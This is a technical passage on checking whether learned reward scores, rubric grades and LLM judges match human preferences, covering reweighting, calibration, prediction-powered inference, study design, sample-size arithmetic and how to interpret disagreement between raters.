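If the new responses contain the same kinds of pairs in different proportions, a developer can reuse the old rankings by giving more weight to the kinds that have become common. Take the earlier example in which people chose the response with the higher rubric score 40% of the time when it was much longer and 70% of the time otherwise. The first kind made up 20% of the original pairs and makes up 90% of the new ones. Each old pair of that kind gets a weight of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and every other pair gets 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. The weighted rate is then

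0.2 × 4.5 × 40% + 0.8 × 0.125 × 70% = 43%

Reweighting has correctly predicted a preference inversion without new rankings. It worked because people's choices within each kind of pair stayed the same. If people had also become less tolerant of long responses, the old rankings would not have shown it.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the same idea to refit a reward model while a language model is training. They weight each old pair of responses, A and B, by how much more likely the current model is to write them:

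weight = (new probability of A × new probability of B) / (old probability of A × old probability of B)

The full formula also contains the probability that people prefer A to B, in both the numerator and the denominator. The method assumes that this probability is the same for both models, so it cancels. In experiments with summaries and chatbot responses, the method produced better models than standard training.

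Reweighting also needs enough old examples of every kind that appears among the new responses. The effective sample size, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), is a standard measure of how much information remains after weighting. In the example above, the 1,000 old pairs have an effective sample size of about 246. If only two of the 1,000 had a much longer higher-scored response, it would be between two and three. Reweighting CoVal's short paragraphs to match GPT-5's structured guides would also leave a small effective sample size, since hardly any of the originals resemble the guides.

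Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested when weighting helps. Their judges gave a probability that an answer was correct. They used labels from one task to adjust those probabilities, then applied the same adjustment to another task. The table shows the average squared error of the adjusted probabilities, so lower is better.

| What changed | No weights | Estimated weights | Exact weights |
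|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of cases, in a test designed to need weights | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| The link between the judge's score and correctness | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |
| The task, using real data | 0.362 | 0.362 | Unknown |

Weighting corrected for a change of mix but not for a change of rule. It also didn't help on the real tasks, where a program could tell the old questions from the new ones almost perfectly by their wording. The two sets overlapped too little for the weights to work, so this failure doesn't show that the rule had also changed.

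Afrin and Shihab also quantify the two-worlds problem. If the true rate for a new case could be either 25% or 75%, and the available data fit both, any single prediction will be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of the worlds. In their experiments, a standard adjustment fitted to the old task made predictions worse in 34% of transfers. Fitting it to 16 labelled answers from the new task reduced that to 12%.

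*Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tries to make reweighting work better for text. It builds on conformal inference, which uses a judge's past errors to put a range around each new score. If 90% of past errors were no larger than 0.8 points, a new score of 3.5 gets a range of 2.7 to 4.3. This range should contain the correct score 90% of the time, provided the new cases resemble the old ones. When they don't, a developer can reweight the past errors so that those from cases similar to the new ones count more.

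It is hard to decide which texts count as similar, because any two long texts differ in many ways unrelated to the judge's mistakes. The paper's method, RoWCI, reduces each text to a short description of the features that explain those mistakes and calculates the weights from that description. When the model, response style or topic changed, its ranges came closer to the intended coverage than those of earlier methods. *Range-GRPO* (2026) has since used RoWCI during training, when every update changes the responses. The coverage guarantee still requires the relation between the description and the judge's errors to stay the same. If people dislike a new habit in the responses that the description leaves out, the weights can't correct for it.

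### Using a rubric to set the scale

Another way to calibrate a score without human rankings is to use a judge's answers to a rubric as the reference. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, do this for search results. For each query, a language model compares documents, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the comparisons into scores. The scores for different queries have no common zero point or unit. To provide one, the judge also answers five yes-or-no questions about each document, such as whether it directly answers the query. The method then adjusts each query's scores to predict those answers:

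calibrated score = τ × original score + α

Here τ and α are numbers fitted for each query, and τ is always positive. The calibration target is the judge's own answers, so no human choices are involved.

In a separate study, 46 paid annotators graded 2,268 documents without seeing the scores. Calibration raised the correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade from 0.538 to 0.795. Counting ties as half, a document that the annotators found useful outscored one they didn't 91.0% of the time, compared with 65.1% for the benchmarks' existing relevance labels. The researchers also compared pairs of search-ranking systems. In 185 comparisons, exactly one of the two metrics, new or old, agreed with the annotators about which system was better. It was the new metric 72.4% of the time, compared with about 53% expected by chance. These results are encouraging, but the annotators'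 questions were designed to resemble the rubric, and the study covered documents, not model responses.

Because τ is positive, calibration never changes the order of documents within a query. A developer could use the same approach to make learned scores comparable across prompts if the prompts shared some criteria, but CoVal's do not. Calibration would not resolve the disagreement over P and Q, because if the learned score puts Q ahead, calibrating it against the rubric could shrink Q's lead but not put P first.

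## How new human rankings can settle the question

Asking people to compare responses such as P and Q shows whether the developer is in the length world or the criteria world. The study also has to collect enough information to distinguish a preference inversion from a judge's mistake, a change of raters or a real division of opinion.

### Designing the study

Take a developer with 10,000 pairs of new responses to real users' prompts. The rubric and the learned score favour the same response in 8,000 pairs and different responses in 2,000. A study that can explain the disagreement has six steps:

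1. Fix the question, the analysis and the number of comparisons in advance. The question determines whether to pair new responses with each other or with an older model's.
2. Draw pairs at random from both groups, for instance 300 from the 2,000 and 300 from the 8,000.
3. Ask people which response they prefer without showing them the scores or the models' names. Put each response first half the time, and let people say that they have no preference.
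4. Have several people judge the same pairs, and show each person one or two pairs twice.
5. Mix in some pairs of original responses.
6. Have people regrade the rubric's criteria for the sampled responses.

Having new raters compare the original responses shows whether they judge differently from the first raters. Suppose the first raters preferred the response with the higher rubric score in 65% of the original pairs, while new raters prefer it in 60% of those pairs and 45% of the new pairs. If the two groups of raters differ by the same amount on both kinds of response, the change of raters accounts for about 5 points of the 20-point fall and the new responses for about 15. Reliably detecting a fall from 65% to 60% takes about 726 comparisons, so a smaller study can rule out only larger changes.

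Having people regrade the criteria reveals any that were misgraded. If they fail E on "cites evidence", E's rubric score drops from 0.65 to 0.15 while F's stays at 0.50, so the rubric and learned scores now both favor F. To limit the halo effect, some of the regraders should be people who have not compared the responses.

The documentation for *CJE*, a software package for correcting judges' scores, describes a test comparing model judges with physicians on 29,511 criterion grades from HealthBench. GPT-4o-mini was overconfident by 24.5 percentage points compared with the physicians' majority, and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 13.0. Landesberg and Narayan, who developed the package's method, add that the two judges differed by up to 73 points on some categories of criteria. In one retrospective run, correcting the judges with 5% of the physicians' grades brought both averages within about 2 points of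 the physicians'. This kind of correction fixes the average but doesn't identify which verdicts were wrong, so the developer still needs human grades for the disputed pairs.

### What the disagreements show

Let d be the share of new pairs on which the two scores disagree. Let q be the share of human choices on those pairs that match the learned score, which is different from the q in the definition of an inversion. Finally, let a be the share of choices on the other pairs that match the winner the scores have in common. If we leave out ties, then

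learned score's accuracy = (1 − d)a + dq

rubric score's accuracy = (1 − d)a + d(1 − q)

When the scores agree, they are right or wrong together, so the first term is the same for both. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

difference in accuracy = d(2q − 1)

In the developer's data, d is 0.2. If people side with the learned score in 40% of their choices on the disputed pairs, the difference is 0.2 × (0.8 − 1) = −0.04, so the learned score is 4 percentage points less accurate than the rubric. If a is 70%, for example, the learned score is 64% accurate and the rubric is 68% accurate.

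The formula also shows that the two accuracies can't differ by more than d. If the scores disagree on only 2% of pairs, replacing one with the other changes accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, even if people agree with the same score on all of those pairs.

Rubric ties add another term. If the rubric ties a share t of the pairs, people side with the learned score in a share s of their choices on those pairs, and each tie counts as half right, the difference becomes

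d(2q − 1) + t(s − ½)

In the earlier example with 40 ties in 100 pairs, the learned score was 3 points behind on the pairs the rubric separated. It gained 4 points on the tied pairs (0.4 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.04) and finished 1 point ahead. A developer whose rubric often ties should therefore sample the tied pairs as a third group.

### Why the study also needs pairs on which the scores agree

Because a cancels out, a developer who only wants to know which score is more accurate can concentrate on the disputed pairs. Those pairs alone aren't enough to detect an inversion or an error that both scores share. In the table below, d is 0.2, people side with the learned score in 90% of their choices on disputed pairs, and only a changes.

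| Choices that match both scores when they agree (a) | Rubric accuracy | Learned accuracy | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 58% | 74% | No inversion, though the rubric misses something |
| 55% | 46% | 62% | Inversion, which the learned score mostly predicts |
| 35% | 30% | 46% | Inversion, and both scores are usually wrong |

The disputed pairs look identical in all three rows. Even if people sided with the learned score every time it disagreed with the rubric grading, there would be an inversion here only if a were below 62.5%.

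Several methods select only cases of disagreement. *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (2024) selects the prompts that best distinguish two models and asks people to judge the responses. It also varies the prompts so that raters don't see the same kind of failure repeatedly.

Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to ten reward models in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*. For each of the 45 pairs of models, they picked the ten response pairs on which the two models' score gaps differed most. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the better response in each pair. It agreed with the top reward model in 91.6% of that model's contests and with the bottom one in 24.9%, although the latter ranked much better on RewardBench 2.

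A figure like 24.9% corresponds to q, not to overall accuracy. If two reward models disagreed on 5% of all pairs and q were 0.25, their overall accuracies would differ by only 2.5 percentage points. The most extreme disagreements may also differ from ordinary ones, so a random sample of disputed pairs gives a better estimate of q. And because a language model made the choices, the comparison can't show which reward model people would agree with more often.

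A study that samples disputed pairs more heavily must correct for this when it calculates overall accuracy. Suppose it samples 300 disputed pairs and 300 agreed pairs. The learned score matches the human ranking on 40% of the disputed pairs (q) and the rubric on the other 60%, while both match it on 70% of the agreed pairs (a). A simple average of the two groups gives the rubric 65% and the learned score 55%. Weighting the groups by their true shares, 20% disputed and 80% agreed, gives 68% and 64%, which reduces the gap from 10 points to 4.

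*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem on websites that use earlier votes to choose which models to compare. If people's choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, fitting it to these votes gives too much weight to the pairs of models compared most often, and the ranking can be wrong even with unlimited votes. The paper corrects this by weighting each vote by one divided by the probability that the site would choose that pair. This works only if every pair has some chance of being chosen, and the paper proves that some random sampling is still needed however much an imperfect judge is used.

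### How many comparisons the study needs

The number of comparisons depends mainly on the smallest difference the developer wants to detect. Suppose the true value of q is 60%, and the developer wants an 80% chance of distinguishing it from an even split (80% "power"), while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when the split really is even. The usual formula is

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / 0.1]² ≈ 194

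The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The square roots measure how much single choices vary when the true rate is 50% and when it is 60%, and 0.1 is the difference to detect. To detect a true rate of 55% instead of 60%, the developer needs about 783 comparisons, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed.

All 194 comparisons must come from disputed pairs. If the developer sampled from all the new pairs, only a fifth would be disputed, and the study would need about 970 comparisons.

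The formula also assumes that the comparisons are independent. Someone who likes short answers will tend to pick the shorter response, so ten choices from one person contain less information than one choice from each of ten people. If each person makes m choices, and the correlation between that person's choices is ρ, the required number of comparisons is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For ten choices per person and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.45, so the developer needs about 281 comparisons from 28 or 29 people.

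Asking several people about the same pair also raises the number of judgments needed. Suppose people side with the learned score 80% of the time on half the disputed pairs and 40% of the time on the rest. Two people's choices on the same pair then have a correlation of about 0.17. With five people per pair, this alone raises the required number of judgments from 194 to about 323, spread over 65 pairs. If both kinds of correlation are present, the increases add up and the total is about 411. A judgment on a new pair therefore improves the estimate of q more than another judgment on an old one. Repeated judgments are still useful for showing whether people disagree about particular pairs.

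Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect of ignoring which ratings came from the same person. They simulated two models, one that matched human raters and one with 30% of its answers altered at random. The ratings came from social media comments that people had labelled in batches of 20. The simulation needed 500 ratings to show a difference in accuracy when it ignored the batches, and 2,500 when it kept each batch's raters together.

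The best number of ratings per item also varied by dataset. For accuracy, it was 1 for the social media comments and 40 for a set of conversations that people had labelled for safety. A pilot study with a few dozen raters would help a developer choose the number.

### Using a judge to save human comparisons

Prediction-powered inference is a way to combine a small number of human judgments with many cheap predictions. A model predicts the human choice for every pair, people judge a random sample, and the sample corrects the predictions:

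estimate = average prediction for all pairs + average of (human choice − prediction) in the sample

Suppose a language-model judge compares 5,000 pairs, each with one response from an older model and one from a newer model, and picks the newer model's response in 64%. People then compare 200 of these pairs and pick the newer model in 55%, while the judge picks it in 65% of the same 200. Subtracting this 10-point difference from 64% gives a corrected estimate of 54%. If the 200 pairs are a random sample, the correction removes the judge's bias on average.

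This saves more labels when the predictions track people's choices more closely. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that the required number of human labels falls by a share equal to the squared correlation between predictions and labels. When the two outcomes are equally common, a judge that matches 75% of human choices has a correlation of 0.5 with them, which saves a quarter of the labels and reduces 194 comparisons to about 146. A judge that matches 60% of choices has a correlation of 0.2 and saves only 4%.

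These savings depend on giving the predictions the right weight. With full weight, as in the formula above, using the judge that matches 60% of choices would require about 60% more human comparisons than using no judge. This is because the difference between its predictions and people's choices varies more than the choices themselves do. The improved version that Chen and colleagues analyse multiplies the predictions by a number chosen to minimise this variation. A useless judge gets a weight near zero, so the estimate relies almost entirely on human choices.

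The learned score's verdicts can't reduce the work of estimating q. On every disputed pair, they give the same prediction, that people will side with the learned score, so the prediction can't correlate with what people do. The size of the score gap might help, since people may side with the learned score more often when the gap is large. A third judge that compares whole responses might also help.

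Sampling disputed and undisputed pairs separately works well with this method. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) reports that dividing the data into groups gives considerably narrower confidence intervals. Sargent and colleagues extend the method to votes that a website collects adaptively. In their simulations, the extended method reduced costs by up to 53% without losing precision.

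The savings matter because human votes are often too few to settle a ranking. Sargent and colleagues cite an October 2026 snapshot of Arena's mathematics leaderboard, in which the top model's true rank could have been anywhere from 1 to 29.

### Testing a score on each new model

Calibrating a score separately for each of several new models takes many human judgments. In the January 2026 revision of *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan propose calibrating once and then testing whether the calibration holds for each new model.

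The calibration step uses a small sample of responses with both a cheap judge's score and a trusted rating. A fitted curve converts the cheap score into an expected rating. The curve can take response length into account, because judges often favour long responses. To test a new model, the developer collects 50 to 200 trusted ratings of its responses and checks whether

average of (trusted rating − expected rating) = 0

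If the average clearly differs from zero, the developer refits the curve with ratings from that model or does not report its absolute score.

Landesberg and Narayan tried this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with five versions of Llama models answering each one. GPT-4.1 nano was the cheap judge, and GPT-5 supplied the trusted ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. They fitted the curve to an ordinary Llama 3.3 70B. The curve passed the test for a rerun of the same model, a version with different instructions and the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. It failed for the deliberately unhelpful version because of the 0.31 overestimate described earlier. The error did not change that version's rank, because its corrected score was still the lowest, at about 0.48 compared with about 0.75 for the others.

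A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in about 95% of repeated studies, but none of the 50 intervals calculated from the cheap judge's raw scores contained it. Testing more prompts narrows such an interval but doesn't remove the judge's bias. After calibration, intervals that also allowed for uncertainty in the fitted curve contained the true value about 95% of the time. The raw scores still put 90.9% of model pairs in the right order, compared with 94.4% for calibrated scores that took length into account.

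In the same experiment, reweighting the old model's responses ordered only 47% of model pairs correctly, even after adjustments that raised the effective sample size above 80%. The old model had rarely written responses typical of the new models, and the estimates of how likely each model was to write a given response were also unreliable.

Because GPT-5 stood in for people, the package's documentation describes the study as "not human validation".

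A calibrated score can also pass because its errors cancel out. Suppose people rate a new model's short responses 0.6 and its long ones 0.5, while the calibrated score gives them 0.4 and 0.7. If there are equally many of each, both averages are 0.55 and the mean error is zero, but the score ranks the long responses higher although people prefer the short ones. Landesberg and Narayan suggest dividing responses into ten bands and checking the mean error in each. Bands based on the score would reveal the errors in this example.

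Small samples can miss an error too. If the differences between trusted and expected ratings have a standard deviation of 0.2, then 50 ratings measure the mean error to within about 0.055, and 200 to within about 0.028. The package can return "inconclusive" as well as a pass or a fail.

A developer can adapt the test to a learned preference score by comparing predicted and observed choices. If the score predicts that people will choose the newer model's response in 70% of pairs on average, but they choose it in only 58%, the mean error is −0.12. With 200 independent comparisons, the standard error is about 0.035, so the score clearly fails the test. The developer must still look at individual pairs to tell scale errors from order errors.

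### How disagreement between raters limits accuracy

No score can match everyone's choices when people disagree, so an accuracy of 64% may be poor or close to the best possible, depending on how much people agree.

*TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' rankings of AI-generated graphic designs, shows how low the limit on a score's agreement with human rankings can be. Five designers ranked four designs for each prompt. They split 3–2 on 47% of the pairs, 4–1 on 36% and 5–0 on 17%. On average, a designer agreed with the panel's majority on 74.1% of pairs. A score that matched the majority on every 4–1 and 5–0 pair and chose at random on the 3–2 pairs would agree with the majority 76.7% of the time.

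Both figures are ceilings for matching a small panel's majority, and chance inflates them. Each designer's own vote counts towards the majority, and five people tossing coins would side with their majority 69% of the time on average. Agreement between two raters is a better guide to how well a score can predict one person's choice. If two randomly chosen people agree with probability A, the highest possible accuracy is at most

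(1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

The vote counts in *TASTE* imply that two designers judging the same pair agreed about 58% of the time, so no score could match more than about 70% of individual choices.

However, human disagreement doesn't explain every low figure. Nine automatic scorers matched the designers' majority on only 50% to 54% of pairs. One of them had been trained on more than 640,000 human comparisons of AI-generated images, but that training barely carried over to graphic design.

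*TripScore* (2025), which scores travel plans, uses a version of the formula that allows more than two answers. Its annotators agreed with one another 71.7% of the time when choosing among three answers, which implies that a typical annotator was right 83.9% of the time. The automatic score matched individual annotators 60.3% of the time, which the same method converts to 68.9% agreement with the right answer. The method assumes that each case has one right answer and that people miss it at random, and neither assumption holds when people want different things.

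### Telling a division of opinion from noise

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined why annotators disagree, using two datasets with several judgments per pair. Even with slight preferences set aside, annotators disagreed about the winner in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In samples checked by hand, differences in length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors in the responses contributed to 14% and 24%. Most disagreements came from taste or from prompts with several reasonable readings.

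Reward models are often too confident about close pairs. On MultiPref pairs with clear agreement, one large reward model gave the response it scored higher an average 84% chance of winning. On pairs that most annotators had called a tie, the average was still 76%. Researchers who recorded only the majority's choice in a new study could easily mistake this error in the size of the preference for an error in the order of the responses.

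*TASTE* tests for opposing groups by counting cycles, in which a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random rankings by five people would produce a cycle in about 21% of prompts. The designers' rankings produced cycles in 6% to 15%, and the paper concludes that the designers shared a weak common order. But this test can miss two opposing groups. If three people rank four designs A, B, C, D and two rank them in reverse, the majority's order is A, B, C, D, with no cycle.

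A more direct test is to see whether the same people take the same side across different pairs. Suppose each person judges ten disputed pairs, and overall they side with the learned score half the time. If everyone chose at random, only about 2% of people would side with the same score on at least nine of their ten pairs. If half the people sided with the learned score 90% of the time and the other half did so 10% of the time, about 74% would. The overall figure is 50% in both cases, but only the second justifies reporting two groups.

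The pairs that each person sees twice help identify noise. People who reverse their own choices often either have weak preferences or aren't paying attention. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found no clear line between consistent and inconsistent people in a dataset of harm ratings, so any cut-off for removing unreliable raters would be somewhat arbitrary. It is safer to report the results with and without the least consistent raters.

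The form of the question also matters, because people who find two answers reasonable have to pick one if the form allows only one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* and suggest letting people mark every answer they consider reasonable. For E and F, a person could mark both "E is better" and "F is better" if either seemed reasonable. In a test of five commercial language models rating toxic comments, the usual approach selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers.

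If the raters really are divided, averaging their rankings produces a score that suits the larger group. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even methods designed to respect diverse views lose those views if they end by choosing a single target. A developer can instead report each group's preference rate, or fit a separate learned score to each group.

### Matching the results to a verdict

The developer should check the judge and the raters before changing the learned score or the rubric, because a fault in the judge or the raters can look like an inversion. The developer can then use half of the new rankings to refit the score or rewrite the rubric, and the other half to test whether the change helped. Testing on the same rankings that guided the change would make it look better than it is.

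| Pattern in the results | Verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Human grades of the criteria reverse many of the rubric's winners, and people prefer the corrected winners | Judge error | Replace the judge and rescore every response |
| New raters also differ from the first raters on the original responses | Change of raters | Withhold a verdict on inversion until the same population ranks both sets |
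| People side with the rubric on most disputed pairs | Order error in the learned score | Refit the learned score with new rankings |
| People prefer the learned score's winners, but less strongly than it predicts | Scale error in the learned score | Refit the size of its gaps |
| People side with the learned score on disputed pairs but still prefer higher rubric scores overall | Missing criterion or wrong weights, without an inversion | Revise the rubric |
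| The same population preferred higher rubric scores among original responses and prefers lower ones among new responses, and human grades confirm the judge's | Preference inversion | Revise the rubric, unless it is meant to protect something people may not choose, such as accuracy |
| People usually reject the winner when the two scores agree | Error shared by both scores | Revise the rubric and refit the learned score, and rank with neither until they pass a new test |
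| The same people consistently side together, in opposite directions | Division of opinion | Report the split and each group's preference |
| The confidence interval for q includes 50%, with no sign of consistent groups | Undecided, or no real preference | Withhold a ranking based on the disputed pairs, or collect more comparisons |
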